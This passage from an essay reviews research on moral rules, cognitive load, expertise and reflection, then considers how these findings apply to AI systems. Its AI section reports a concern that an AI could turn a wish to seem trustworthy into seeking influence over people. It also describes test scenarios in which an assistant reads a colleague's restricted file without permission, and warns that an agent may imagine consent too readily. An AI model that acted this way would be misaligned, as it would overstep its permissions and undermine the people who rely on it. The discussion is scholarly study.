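The second prediction is more useful. If people who discussed many cases learned to accept the harmless ones while still condemning the harmful ones, that would suggest they had cared about harm all along. Researchers would need to include both kinds of case, because people might become more tolerant of everything simply by getting used to the subject.

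Mental load affects people's reasons more than their judgments. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) describes a preregistered study of 1,686 people. The researchers expected that people under load would give fewer reasons and more often be dumbfounded or change their judgment. Load did reduce reason-giving and increase dumbfounding, but it did not change people's judgments.

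This makes dumbfounding weaker evidence that people have no reasons. Someone who can only say "it's just wrong" may have reasons she could have given with more attention to spare, and a demanding interview may take up some of that attention. But the result also suggests that people can judge without having their reasons in mind. They could be applying a rule whose purpose they would remember later, or valuing the rule for itself and looking for reasons only because someone asked.

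### What the rules might stand in for

Levine and colleagues propose that the richer concern behind a rule is what the people affected would agree to. In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on their theory, and several are relevant to what happens when people think beyond a rule.

Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory has trouble with more of our ordinary moral judgments than Levine and colleagues admit, including judgments about animals and future generations. A hen cannot bargain with a farmer, and people born in 2200 have nothing to offer us in return for a stable climate. Lloyd adds that rival theories based on duties or consequences explain more judgments than Levine and colleagues claim. Altruism raises a similar problem. According to *Altruism and normative bargaining* (2026), the theory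 may have to put more weight on the bargains people would make under conditions that ought to hold, and less on those they would make under actual conditions.

*What is morality for?* (2026) makes much the same point as Agrawal and Danks, that resource rationality also works with other moral theories, including forms of consequentialism. So people who think beyond a rule when the stakes are high may not be imagining a bargain. Suppose a man follows the rule "don't buy battery eggs" and, with more time, starts to think about how the hens live. His richer concern has returned, but a researcher who checked only whether he was splitting the benefits fairly would miss it.

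Mullen and Bauman question whether people can imagine a bargain accurately. Negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how much others will agree with it, and these misunderstandings can persist even after they negotiate. If Hank imagines talking to his neighbour, he may conclude that she would happily accept $2,000 out of his $1 million. More thought would then make his judgment more complicated and more selfish. The rule against touching her house would protect her better, and people who know they have this bias could reasonably keep the rule even when they have plenty of time to think. Mullen and Bauman also think the theory mainly covers fairness and leaves out concerns such as loyalty and purity. Some people who condemn Julie and Mark may be thinking of purity.

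Kardos (2026), in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, challenges the idea that people use less demanding methods of judgment when they lack capacity and better ones when they have it. Kardos thinks the methods may not form such a neat hierarchy. People prefer particular kinds of judgment, and habitual decisions persist, so computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method someone uses. If Kardos is right, extra time may leave a person's answer unchanged even though the rule isn't one of her values. She may just be used to judging that way, or like the certainty of a rule.

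In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), Levine and colleagues welcome the commentaries as constructive and use them to revise the theory. They cover possible extensions, challenges and wider applications, and accept that the discussion has clarified the theory's limitations. Extending the theory so that imaginary bargainers can speak for hens and for people not yet born would let it cover many more judgments, but would also make it harder to distinguish from the simpler idea that people care about hens and future generations directly.

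### Habits that outlast their reasons

The habits that Kardos mentions come from what psychologists call model-free learning. A model-free learner finds out by trial and error how well an action tends to work, and stores only the result. A model-based learner builds a picture of how the world works and uses it to predict what an action would lead to. Suppose a boy's friends have been angry every time he broke a promise. As a model-free learner, he will come to feel that breaking promises is bad, without having to think of his friends. He may go on feeling this even where nobody would be angry with him, such as on a desert island.

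This comes close to a rule replacing the concerns behind it. It could also explain why more thought may not fix Baron's overgeneralised rules, since the boy's feeling doesn't depend on a prediction he could correct. But a stored feeling like this can still change with experience. If he keeps it only because keeping promises has worked well, it should weaken when keeping them starts to work badly. If he has come to value keeping promises for its own sake, he may regret the bad results without valuing the rule any less.

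Researchers tested something like this in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. Participants saw the outcomes of their decisions in a series of moral dilemmas. Weighing costs against benefits led to good outcomes for some participants, and following moral rules did for others. As the title indicates, these outcomes affected how much people relied on each approach. In the second experiment, with 380 participants, the researchers changed "feedback" to "outcomes" in one question so that people wouldn't think someone was telling them the right answers.

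The participants learned this within a single session, without extra time or higher stakes. This suggests that many people follow moral rules at least partly because they expect good results, and will rely on them less if the results are bad. But a change in the average doesn't mean everyone changed. Some participants may have kept to their rules whatever happened, like the one-third of participants in Trujillo and colleagues' study who followed the rule at both low and high stakes.

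## Whether experts use more of the context or less

If practice refines moral judgment, experienced people should respond to more of a situation than beginners do, even when they are busy. Findings about experts seem to conflict. Chess masters and fire commanders take in far more at a glance than beginners do. But a rule that uses only a few cues can predict many of the decisions magistrates make about bail, and a simple formula often makes better diagnoses than a clinician.

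### Seeing more at a glance

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed three players positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed 16 correctly, the strong amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others, so he didn't simply have a better memory. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, but much less than on real ones.

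Chase and Simon reasoned that masters and beginners alike can hold only about five items in short-term memory, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five, which they called chunks. He keeps only a label for each chunk in short-term memory and uses it to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory. Chase and Simon tested only one master, but the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found the same pattern. In *Expert Chess Memory*, a later study by Fernand Gobet and Simon, masters used even larger chunks.

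De Groot also found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players, and perhaps fewer, but they consider better ones. So an expert can consider few options and still respond to many cues.

The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar among fire commanders, who rarely have time to compare options in an orderly way. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though Klein and two colleagues had expected them to choose between two. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the commander recognises the kind of fire he is facing, which brings a plausible action to mind. He imagines carrying it out and adjusts it if he foresees a problem. He turns to the next most plausible action only if he can't fix the first. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. It takes little time, but it draws on everything that lets the commander recognise the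 fire, such as how the flames are spreading and whether the house is about to collapse.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. By asking about particular babies, the researchers identified a range of cues, including some that had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so the nurses had learned a reversal without being able to state it. Dancy says that moral reasons can reverse in a similar way, counting for an act in one case and against it in another.

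The nurses were making medical judgments, not moral ones, although the two can be hard to separate. A nurse who notices that a patient is frightened has also noticed a reason to stay with him. Patricia Benner and her colleagues, who studied nurses through interviews and observation, argued that clinical and ethical skill develop together. But admired nurses' stories about their work can't show how many cues affect their moral decisions.

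### Few cues in court and clinic

Mandeep Dhami's *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) compared two models of bail decisions in two English courts. In one, the court weighs all the relevant information and adds it up, as due process seems to require. In the other, the matching heuristic, the court considers one cue at a time and stops at the first that counts against the defendant.

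To fit the heuristic, a researcher takes some of the cases and calculates how often each cue went with a decision against the defendant. Suppose magistrates decided against the defendant in 90% of hearings where the prosecution opposed bail, 80% of those where an earlier bench had detained him, and 60% of those with a serious charge. The rule uses the prosecution's view first, the earlier bench's decision second and the charge third. It predicts a punitive decision as soon as one cue goes against the defendant, and bail if none does. The researcher tries the rule with one cue, then two, and so on, keeps the number of cues that works best, and tests the resulting rule on the remaining cases.

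In both courts, the heuristic predicted decisions better than the full weighing. The cues that mattered were the earlier decisions of the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck". *On getting inside the judge's mind* (Dhami and Belton, 2017) says that research more generally suggests judges depart from the ideal of weighing everything.

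A magistrate who follows the prosecution may still care about the defendant's liberty and the public's safety. She may trust someone else to have weighed them, as Sunstein's law students do when they ask what Justice Scalia would think.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on how much information experts use. He concluded that they often use no more than novices but are better at picking out what is relevant, so we can't measure expertise by how much information someone uses. For instance, experienced auditors judging whether an accounting error was serious relied heavily on its effect on net income.

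Comparisons with statistical formulas give another reason to doubt that experts make good use of complicated information. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also describe a later analysis of 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a crude formula that gives every cue the same weight can match or beat experts, as long as each cue counts in the right direction.

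The most informative of these studies is Lewis Goldberg's from 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 personality scales. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments to capture how that clinician usually weighted the scores. The formula ignored the clinician's departures from those weights, yet it was almost always more accurate than the clinician on new cases. So most of the departures were evidently inconsistency, not responses to something important about the patient. But the clinicians saw only test scores, which gave them little context to notice. A doctor who has met the patient may have better reasons for making an exception.

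### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the reasoning

A rule can predict a person's decisions without being the rule she uses. Suppose a magistrate ignores what the prosecution says and weighs the charge and the defendant's record herself. If the prosecution weighs the same facts and reaches the same conclusion in 90 cases out of 100, the rule "follow the prosecution" will predict 90% of her decisions.

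This explanation doesn't fit Dhami's results very well. The earlier decisions that predicted the judges' own were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. They should have been if everyone was weighing the same facts. The heuristic also predicted magistrates' decisions on invented cases. But the psychologist Arndt Bröder pointed out another weakness in Dhami's comparison. The heuristic could use however many cues worked best, while its rival had to use them all.

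Formulas that add up cues can be just as misleading. Suppose a doctor discusses a patient's illness with his family only if they have asked and he has agreed. We could give one point for the request and one for the consent, and predict that she will talk to them if the total is two. This would be right every time, but it treats the request and the consent as separate reasons, when the request gives the doctor no reason to talk unless the patient has consented.

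Researchers who allowed for Bröder's criticism fitted both kinds of model to 639 cases decided by two traffic judges in Israel. The heuristic used fewer than two cues on average and the weighted sum used between six and nine, yet they predicted new cases about equally well. The fit alone therefore can't show whether the judges used almost none of the information or a good deal of it. Neither model did very well. The heuristic was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

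The same analysis found that one judge responded to combinations of features, such as being Arab and absent from court or being Jewish and young, and the other did not. The first judge was using more of the context, but few people would call that better judgment. Experience also hadn't led the two judges to rely on the same cues, since there was almost no correlation between the cues that predicted a harsh sentence from each.

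Averaging across cases can also hide what an expert knows. Imagine a doctor who sees eight kinds of case equally often. In one kind, the family's wishes change her chance of choosing a treatment by 40 percentage points, and in the other seven they make no difference. The average effect is five points. Suppose a researcher has 200 of her cases, half with families who want the treatment and half with families who don't, and she chooses it about half the time. Chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more between the two halves in about half of such samples, so the researcher would probably conclude that she ignores families' wishes.

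### When experience can be trusted

Kahneman studied the errors of intuition and Klein its successes. They expected to disagree, but they named the same two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular, so that cues a person can notice reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn what the cues predict. Firefighting and much of medicine meet these conditions fairly well. Long-range political forecasting doesn't, so decades of experience don't help forecasters much. People can't tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how it feels, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether to trust her intuition.

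Skill can also vary between professions and between tasks within a profession. Shanteau listed livestock judges, test pilots and accountants among the professions with expertise, and court judges and psychiatrists among those without it. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they are good at some of their tasks and not at others.

Moral practice seems to be patchy in the same way. The nurse at the walk-in clinic soon finds out whether a man she took out of turn was as ill as he looked. Over the years she could become very good at judging need, and perhaps at telling when a patient is lying or afraid. But she doesn't learn from what happens afterwards how much need should count against fairness. If the other patients complain, she learns that they mind waiting, but not whether she was wrong.

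Bail decisions give even worse feedback. A magistrate may hear about it if a man she releases disappears, but she will never know whether a man she detained would have come back. She can therefore learn from experience that leniency is risky, but hardly ever that detention was unnecessary. Feedback can also mislead when a judgment causes the outcome it predicts. Kahneman and Klein mention a physician who checked his hunches about who was developing typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true. A manager who treats a new employee as dishonest may likewise confirm her suspicion by making him resentful enough to act dishonestly.

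So we should expect experience to improve moral perception more than moral weighing. People may learn to notice many more things that bear on their values without learning how much each should count.

### Philosophers with time to think

Moral philosophers lack clear feedback too, but they have years to think and know the standard dilemmas well. If limited time and attention make moral judgment crude or unstable, philosophers should do better than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order in which people judged pairs of cases, such as Switch and Footbridge. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments, they analysed answers from 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree.

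The philosophers' principles shifted as well. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The share of the philosophers who endorsed it was 62% in one order and 46% in the other.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then gave people a better chance to avoid these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, which involved saving five people by either pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar or dropping him through a trapdoor. They also chose between programmes against a disease or a nuclear accident, in problems modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's. Half were told to consider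 arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long as the rest.

| Judgment | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: pushing and switching are equally good or bad | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Switch second) |
| Ethics specialists: the two cases are equally good or bad | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
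| Philosophers: choose the gamble | 79% ("die") | 32% ("saved") |
| Non-philosophers: choose the gamble | 83% ("die") | 43% ("saved") |

Philosophers were about as susceptible to the effects of order and wording as everyone else, even those who said they were experts on these problems or had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Reflection didn't reduce these effects, but it did make people draw more distinctions. Among those told to reflect, 39% rated the two boxcar cases the same, compared with 54% of the others.

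Seeing one case first might sometimes give people a good reason to judge the second differently, if it draws attention to a similarity between them that is easy to miss. But ethics specialists already know both cases, so they shouldn't need the reminder.

The effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not replicate in 2015, so the evidence that order changes judgments about principles is weaker than the evidence that it changes judgments about cases. Order also matters mainly in difficult dilemmas, and it does not lead people to approve of clear wrongs such as murder for fun.

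Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing, including the one in Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem. Overall, framing significantly influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople. The average effect was smaller among the philosophers, but not significantly so. Philosophers did seem better at ignoring whether a question mentioned the swimmers someone would save from a shark or the fisherman he would kill. This advantage is uncertain, however, because the effect among laypeople would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

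In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the standard methods of ethics against conclusions drawn from such studies. One reason for caution is that philosophers don't normally settle a question in two minutes. They compare a case with dozens of others, publish an argument and hear from critics. A survey of their first or second thoughts may be weak evidence of the conclusions they would reach through that process.

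Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of real cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and people without legal training. They found order effects and a second bias, in which making a judgment partway through a case, instead of just reading the information, changes later judgments. They found no evidence that the legal professionals were less prone to these biases.

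These results count against the idea that experts simply use fewer cues. The philosophers and lawyers also responded to the order in which information arrived, which most of them would presumably call irrelevant, so sensitivity to context can make a judgment worse.

The theories philosophers accept give a rough idea of where longer reflection leads, and decades of professional thought have not led them to agree on one simple theory. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. (They could choose more than one.) About 63% would divert the trolley in Switch, but only 22% would push the man in Footbridge.

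This doesn't prove that reflection leaves values complicated. Each philosopher might have moved towards a different simple theory. Philosophers also have professional reasons to disagree, and someone who accepts consequentialism may still value knowledge and friendship as well as happiness. The trolley answers are more informative, because many philosophers still treat Switch and Footbridge differently after knowing the cases for years. By Bartels's argument, they must be considering something besides a ban on killing and the number of lives.

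### Few cues in each case, many in memory

The two views of expertise would be compatible if practice moved distinctions from scarce working memory into ample long-term memory. An expert could then decide each case on one or two cues but know many more, and know when each one matters. Beginners would have to work out which cues matter on the spot, and would run out of working memory.

Chess provides the best support. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, although they can hold no more items in mind than anyone else. Their advantage nearly disappears when the pieces are placed at random, because the stored patterns are then useless. Shanteau's auditors fit too, since they have to store the knowledge of which cue to use.

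There is also some experimental evidence about how the change happens. In 2007 Robert Nosofsky and Bryan Bergert gave people long training, with feedback, in making judgments from several cues. Their participants learned to combine related cues into larger ones, then applied simple rules to these, one at a time. Each larger cue contained several of the original ones, though an observer who saw the participants checking fewer things might say they had simplified.

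The explanation works less well for bail. Magistrates who follow the prosecution in case after case don't need to know which cues matter where, and they get little of the feedback that would teach them. Storing distinctions in long-term memory also isn't enough by itself, since philosophers know the distinction between Switch and Footbridge and the arguments about it, yet their verdicts still shift with the order of the cases. Practice probably produces a rich store of distinctions when people can learn from outcomes that they were wrong. Without such feedback, it may produce a habit of deferring to others, or personal patterns like those of the traffic judge.

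If the explanation is right for at least some moral judgments, working memory does little to limit how much a person can value. The moral outlook with 20 interacting features needed 210 weights, far fewer than the 50,000 chess patterns. Too little experience or too little good feedback could still simplify a person's values, but a lack of room in long-term memory probably would not.

Researchers could test this with a moral version of the random chessboard. They could ask student and experienced nurses to decide who should be seen first, in realistic cases and then in cases that combine the same features in ways that never occur on a ward. Half of each group would also have to remember a pattern of dots while deciding. If experienced nurses rely on stored distinctions, they should respond to more differences between the realistic cases than students do, even while remembering the dots, and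 lose most of that advantage on the scrambled cases. The researchers would have to analyse decisions about each kind of patient separately, because an average across all patients would miss most of what a nurse knows. She might consider only breathing and skin colour when a man is turning grey, and only a frightened child's age and whether anyone is with the child.

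## How far the human evidence applies to artificial agents

Most of the human evidence is about people who have too little time or attention for the decision they face. Richard Ngo thinks artificial agents could end up with simpler values for almost the opposite reason: they have thought about their values and reorganised them. His 2023 post *Value systematization* defines this process as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones.

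### Simplicity that comes from reflection

Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, then come to care mainly about welfare, which covers many of those intuitions. Other people extend their concern for those around them to a far wider circle, or combine many worries about nature into an environmentalist identity. Ngo compares these changes with physics, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity.

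Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and "conservatism", or preserving existing values, because an agent that simplifies its values may have to give up some of what it cared about. The change can be drastic. For example, a woman who valued honesty for itself might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo worries that an AI system could likewise turn a value such as appearing trustworthy into the broader value of gaining influence over people.

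The nurse's queue is also simple, but she uses it because she has no time to think. The utilitarian spent time and effort thinking to reach her principle. Her morality is simple in a different sense, since she values only one thing but may need many cues to decide what to do. More time should therefore lead the nurse to replace her shortcut with a richer judgment, but it gives the utilitarian more opportunity to simplify. An artificial agent with almost unlimited time to think might have no use for rules of thumb and still end up with very simple values.

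Limits play a smaller part in Ngo's argument. He points out that human brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial neural networks, so advanced AI systems probably won't need to simplify as much as people do to match human abilities. But the usual way of training networks also favours simple solutions. Training can also narrow a system's values. If developers train a system that values resources in general only where money is the sole resource, it may end up valuing just money.

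### Would an agent want simpler values?

One commenter on Ngo's post asked why an agent that values several things would rewrite itself to value something else. Suppose a politician cares only about Alice and Bob. She may try to improve the whole economy because that helps them, and to save time she may judge most policies by their effect on growth, but she would still be doing this for Alice and Bob. People sometimes forget that a broad aim was only a means, and the commenter thinks an ideal agent never would.

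Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, and that a capable mind would notice this and correct it. That is a good reason to make values more definite, but not necessarily simpler. The moral outlook with 210 weights gives a verdict in every case without a single principle behind it. Another commenter observed that someone whose rules conflict can add an exception, so that her rules become more fine-grained, as a chess player's do with practice. Ngo's better argument for simplicity is that if developers reward an AI system for describing its intentions accurately before it acts, the system might learn to favour intentions it can explain quickly.

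Another reply was that the urge to systematize values may be a cultural habit, which people learned from science's search for general principles and then applied to morality. Haidt found that even among Westerners, educated people were the most likely to want a justification for every moral judgment and to look for it in harm to someone. If the reply is right, Ngo's human examples reflect a particular tradition more than a general tendency of minds. A language model might still learn the habit from text written in that tradition.

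People can also adopt a simple theory without acquiring simple values. A self-described utilitarian may believe that only welfare matters, yet still feel bound by her promises and do far more for her own children than the theory allows.

### Whether people are good evidence about AI

Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, think their field has neglected the evidence that people provide. People do come to care about things, including other people and sometimes animals with far less power than they have, so some process must produce those values. There is no similar guarantee for the idealised agents that theorists imagine. Evolution shaped how people learn rather than giving them values directly, and each person's values grow out of that learning and her experience. An artificial learner might therefore acquire values in a similar way without repeating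 human evolution. The same principles might also work in systems far more capable than people, just as aeroplanes use the same aerodynamic principles as birds to carry much heavier loads.

Critics reply that human values may depend on conditions that AI systems won't share. People have roughly similar amounts of power, so they usually need each other's cooperation. They often treat animals badly because they don't need animals' cooperation. Human values may also seem stable only because people cannot rewrite their own minds. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions don't yet constrain AI systems. Ngo himself warns against relying too much on human morality, because he thinks it is where people have the strongest urge to systematize, while hardly anyone feels that urge about their taste in food.

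These objections are stronger against assuming that a human result holds for AI systems than against studying what produces it. We can't use the mental load experiments to predict how often an AI system will follow a rule, but they give some idea of what happens to judgments when a mind runs short of attention. That is useful if we know whether the system runs short of anything similar.

### The human limits one by one

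Griffiths argues that we should expect machines to resemble people when they face the same limits. The table applies this to moral judgment.

| Limit | If an artificial agent shares it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | It may settle for a crude account of what is good and miss rare exceptions | It can learn exceptions that few people ever meet |
| Computation during a decision | It should use cruder procedures when it is short of time, with its values unchanged | It has no need of rules to save effort |
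| Communication | It may learn rules without the reasons for them | It can receive another system's rules, reasons and mistakes all together |

A short life affects how people learn as well as how much. Griffiths notes that exploring is worth more to a learner with more time to use what it discovers. So the child who always shares her toys may be learning sensibly for someone with one short life. AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the best human Go players, practised for the equivalent of several lifetimes. But even a system trained on a vast amount of text may get only a few sentences about what a new user wants. It then has the human problem of learning from little evidence, and could learn "keep my appointments" without learning when the user would want it to cancel one.

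According to Griffiths, people break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. An agent with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal. Go experts sometimes found the new programs' play alien because they couldn't identify the subgoals behind particular moves. An agent that made moral decisions by planning directly to its final goal wouldn't need "keep your promises" as an intermediate step. But the people around it would find its decisions equally hard to understand, and they might insist that it keep its promises anyway.

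Machines can copy what they have learned directly, so a copied system would get a rule's exceptions and any errors along with the rule. Copies with the same errors could not correct each other, whereas people who learned a rule badly would probably have made different mistakes and could. Systems that instruct each other in words share the human limit on communication, and could lose the reasons behind a rule just as parents and children do. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe, which would face many of the same limits as people because it has little power and only slow, limited contact with Earth.

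Limited computation can mean too little thinking during a decision or too little room to store what the agent has learned. The load experiments test only the first, because remembering a pattern of dots doesn't remove anything a person has learned. An agent with too little storage would have to merge or drop some distinctions, and more time to think wouldn't bring them back. Human experts seem to have plenty of long-term storage, and current language models probably do too. Even a small model has about seven billion adjustable numbers, though it needs them for everything it knows, not only for morality.

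Researchers could separate limits on thinking from limits on storage more easily in AI systems than in people. They could vary how long one model thinks, and then compare small and large models that have the same training and equal time to think. The limit would be on thinking if only the time changed how many cues affected the models' judgments, and on storage if only the size did.

### A proposal to think harder when it is worth it

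Wu and colleagues suggest that since AI systems don't face the computational limits of human minds, developers could have them always use the most accurate moral procedure, however much effort it takes. Levine and colleagues, in their 2025 proposal for AI, reply in effect that computation still costs money and time. They want AI systems to choose among procedures as they think people do, by weighing accuracy against cost. The ideal is again what the people affected would agree to. An agent should pick the procedure m that gives the largest value of:

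expected mutual benefit of the result − cost of using m

They measure mutual benefit by Nash's product of gains.

An agent can abandon a rule because computation has become more efficient, without any change in what it values. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and points are deducted for computation. Following a rule loses no points and gives the right answer in nine cases out of ten, while simulating a negotiation always gives the right answer but loses 0.20. An agent that always follows the rule averages 0.90, one that always negotiates averages 0.80, and one that negotiates only when the rule would give the wrong answer averages 0.98. If computation becomes ten times more efficient, the deduction falls to 0.02 and the three averages become 0.90, 0.98 and 0.998. Always negotiating now beats always following the rule, and choosing between them adds only 0.018. If working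 out which method to use loses more than that, the agent should negotiate every time.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four models from 2025: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They used 240 stories about AI agents that could break a rule. In 120 "hard" cases, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. For example, a research assistant needs one number from a colleague's restricted file to win a $1 million grant. The colleague can't be reached, but a mistake in the permissions lets the assistant read the file. In 120 "easy" cases, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit. In the easy version of that story, the file contains confidential genetic data and the number would save about 15 minutes.

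The researchers gave the models one of four instructions: answer with a plain yes or no, apply rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between rules and negotiation. All four approaches were nearly perfect on the easy cases. Applying rules took little text but often gave the wrong answer in the hard cases. Simulated negotiation was nearly perfect on both but took the most text. Models that chose their own method mostly used rules in the easy cases and negotiation more often in the hard ones, so they were fairly accurate with a moderate amount of text. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most.

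The researchers set the right answers by asking what would benefit everyone, so "accurate" here means that a model agreed with contractualism. In one hard case, an assistant can rescue a project by opening an email thread in a colleague's private archive. DeepSeek R1 said no when asked for a plain answer, and the researchers counted this as a mistake. Many people would agree with the model, just as the majority in Levine's experiment on Hank and his neighbour rejected every kind of damage.

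The right answer was also to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. A model that broke rules whenever the benefits were large would have got full marks without imagining any negotiation. The models also had instructions to use rules in ordinary or low-stakes cases and to negotiate in unusual cases with higher stakes. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow this advice, but not that they would work it out for themselves.

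The proposal has an advantage over a fixed list of rules, because an agent that knows what a rule is for can notice when the rule no longer serves that purpose. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party to which all the neighbours have agreed. But an agent that can set a rule aside by imagining someone's consent may imagine it too readily. Mullen and Bauman's worry about self-serving bargains applies more strongly to an assistant that has a deadline and access to other people's files.

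### Rules, stakes and extra thinking in language models

Wu and colleagues also put their stories about the clinic and the blue doors to three language models that are now mainly of historical interest, asking each question 50 times. In the clinic case, higher stakes raised GPT-4's rating for treating someone out of turn from 3.4 to 4.8, much like the change in people. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 whom the doctor should treat first, it always named the first patient in line. Mixtral favoured breaking the queue at both levels of stakes, and GPT-3.5 often failed the comprehension questions.

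*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models, and 19 of them favoured following the rule in the basic version of each scenario. For most developers, newer models did so more firmly than older ones. If models followed rules mainly because they lacked computation, the more capable ones should do it less. More likely, their developers trained them to follow rules. Most models still moved towards breaking the rule when the researchers added details about consequences, emotions or relationships.

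Many current models can write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers can control roughly how much they write. This allows a cleaner test than any with people, because the same model can answer with more or less thinking. *HarvestBench* (2026) used this method to study whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. When agents were instructed to act morally, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's thinking allowance from 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) to 8,000 cut the share of animals it drove over from 8.3% to 2.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't change. Without the instruction, more thinking made no difference. So extra thinking helped some models apply a concern that the instruction had given them, but there was no sign that too little thinking had been hiding a concern they already had.

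Extra thought can also make models stricter about rules. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared real deliberation with meaningless filler in a set of cases where following a rule would harm someone. With deliberation, OLMo-3 was 12 percentage points more likely to follow the rule and about 8 points less likely to break it. Llama-3.1 mostly shifted from breaking the rule to asking the person in charge. If Greene's model applied to machines, deliberation should have made both more willing to break the rule.

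A model's written reasoning may not decide its answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used a model's internal state before any visible thinking to predict whether it would refuse a request or comply, with about 88% accuracy. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Bago and De Neys found something similar in people.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that reasoning made models more honest, although the reasoning was often a poor guide to what they did. Rewording the question or adding noise to a model's internal activity changed dishonest answers more easily than honest ones. The researchers therefore suspect that writing more text moves a model towards a stable, honest default. They say people, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think. But Köbis and his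 colleagues pooled studies of people and found the opposite for lies with no particular victim.

Other tests have found that thinking has little effect in either direction. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that turning on the reasoning mode of five leading models changed how often they reported using each ethical theory by at most five percentage points, with no consistent direction. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models agreed with people's quick votes on 100 dilemmas between 62% and 88% of the time, and with their slower votes about as often. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce cognitive biases. Irrelevant numbers still distorted the models' estimates, much as the order of the cases still affected philosophers' judgments after reflection.

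Researchers can also look inside a model, and might eventually learn more about its values that way than from its answers. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found that three small models represent questions about rules differently from questions about consequences, and separately from whether the act is acceptable. But Shi cautions that distinguishing the two kinds of question does not mean a model has adopted a moral theory. The method also identified the type of question in only 19 of 32 newly worded examples, which guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A simple keyword search identified 24.

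Ngo's prediction is about how values develop, so a single test of a model's judgments can't settle it. One experiment found that models' values become more coherent as the models get larger, which would be a first step towards what he predicts. *Incoherent Values?* uses a new test and concludes that models' values are not yet fully coherent. An agent is incoherent in this sense if, for example, it prefers a large donation to a small one, the small one to a day's holiday, and the holiday to the large donation. Nobody could say which of the three it values most, whether its values are simple or complicated.
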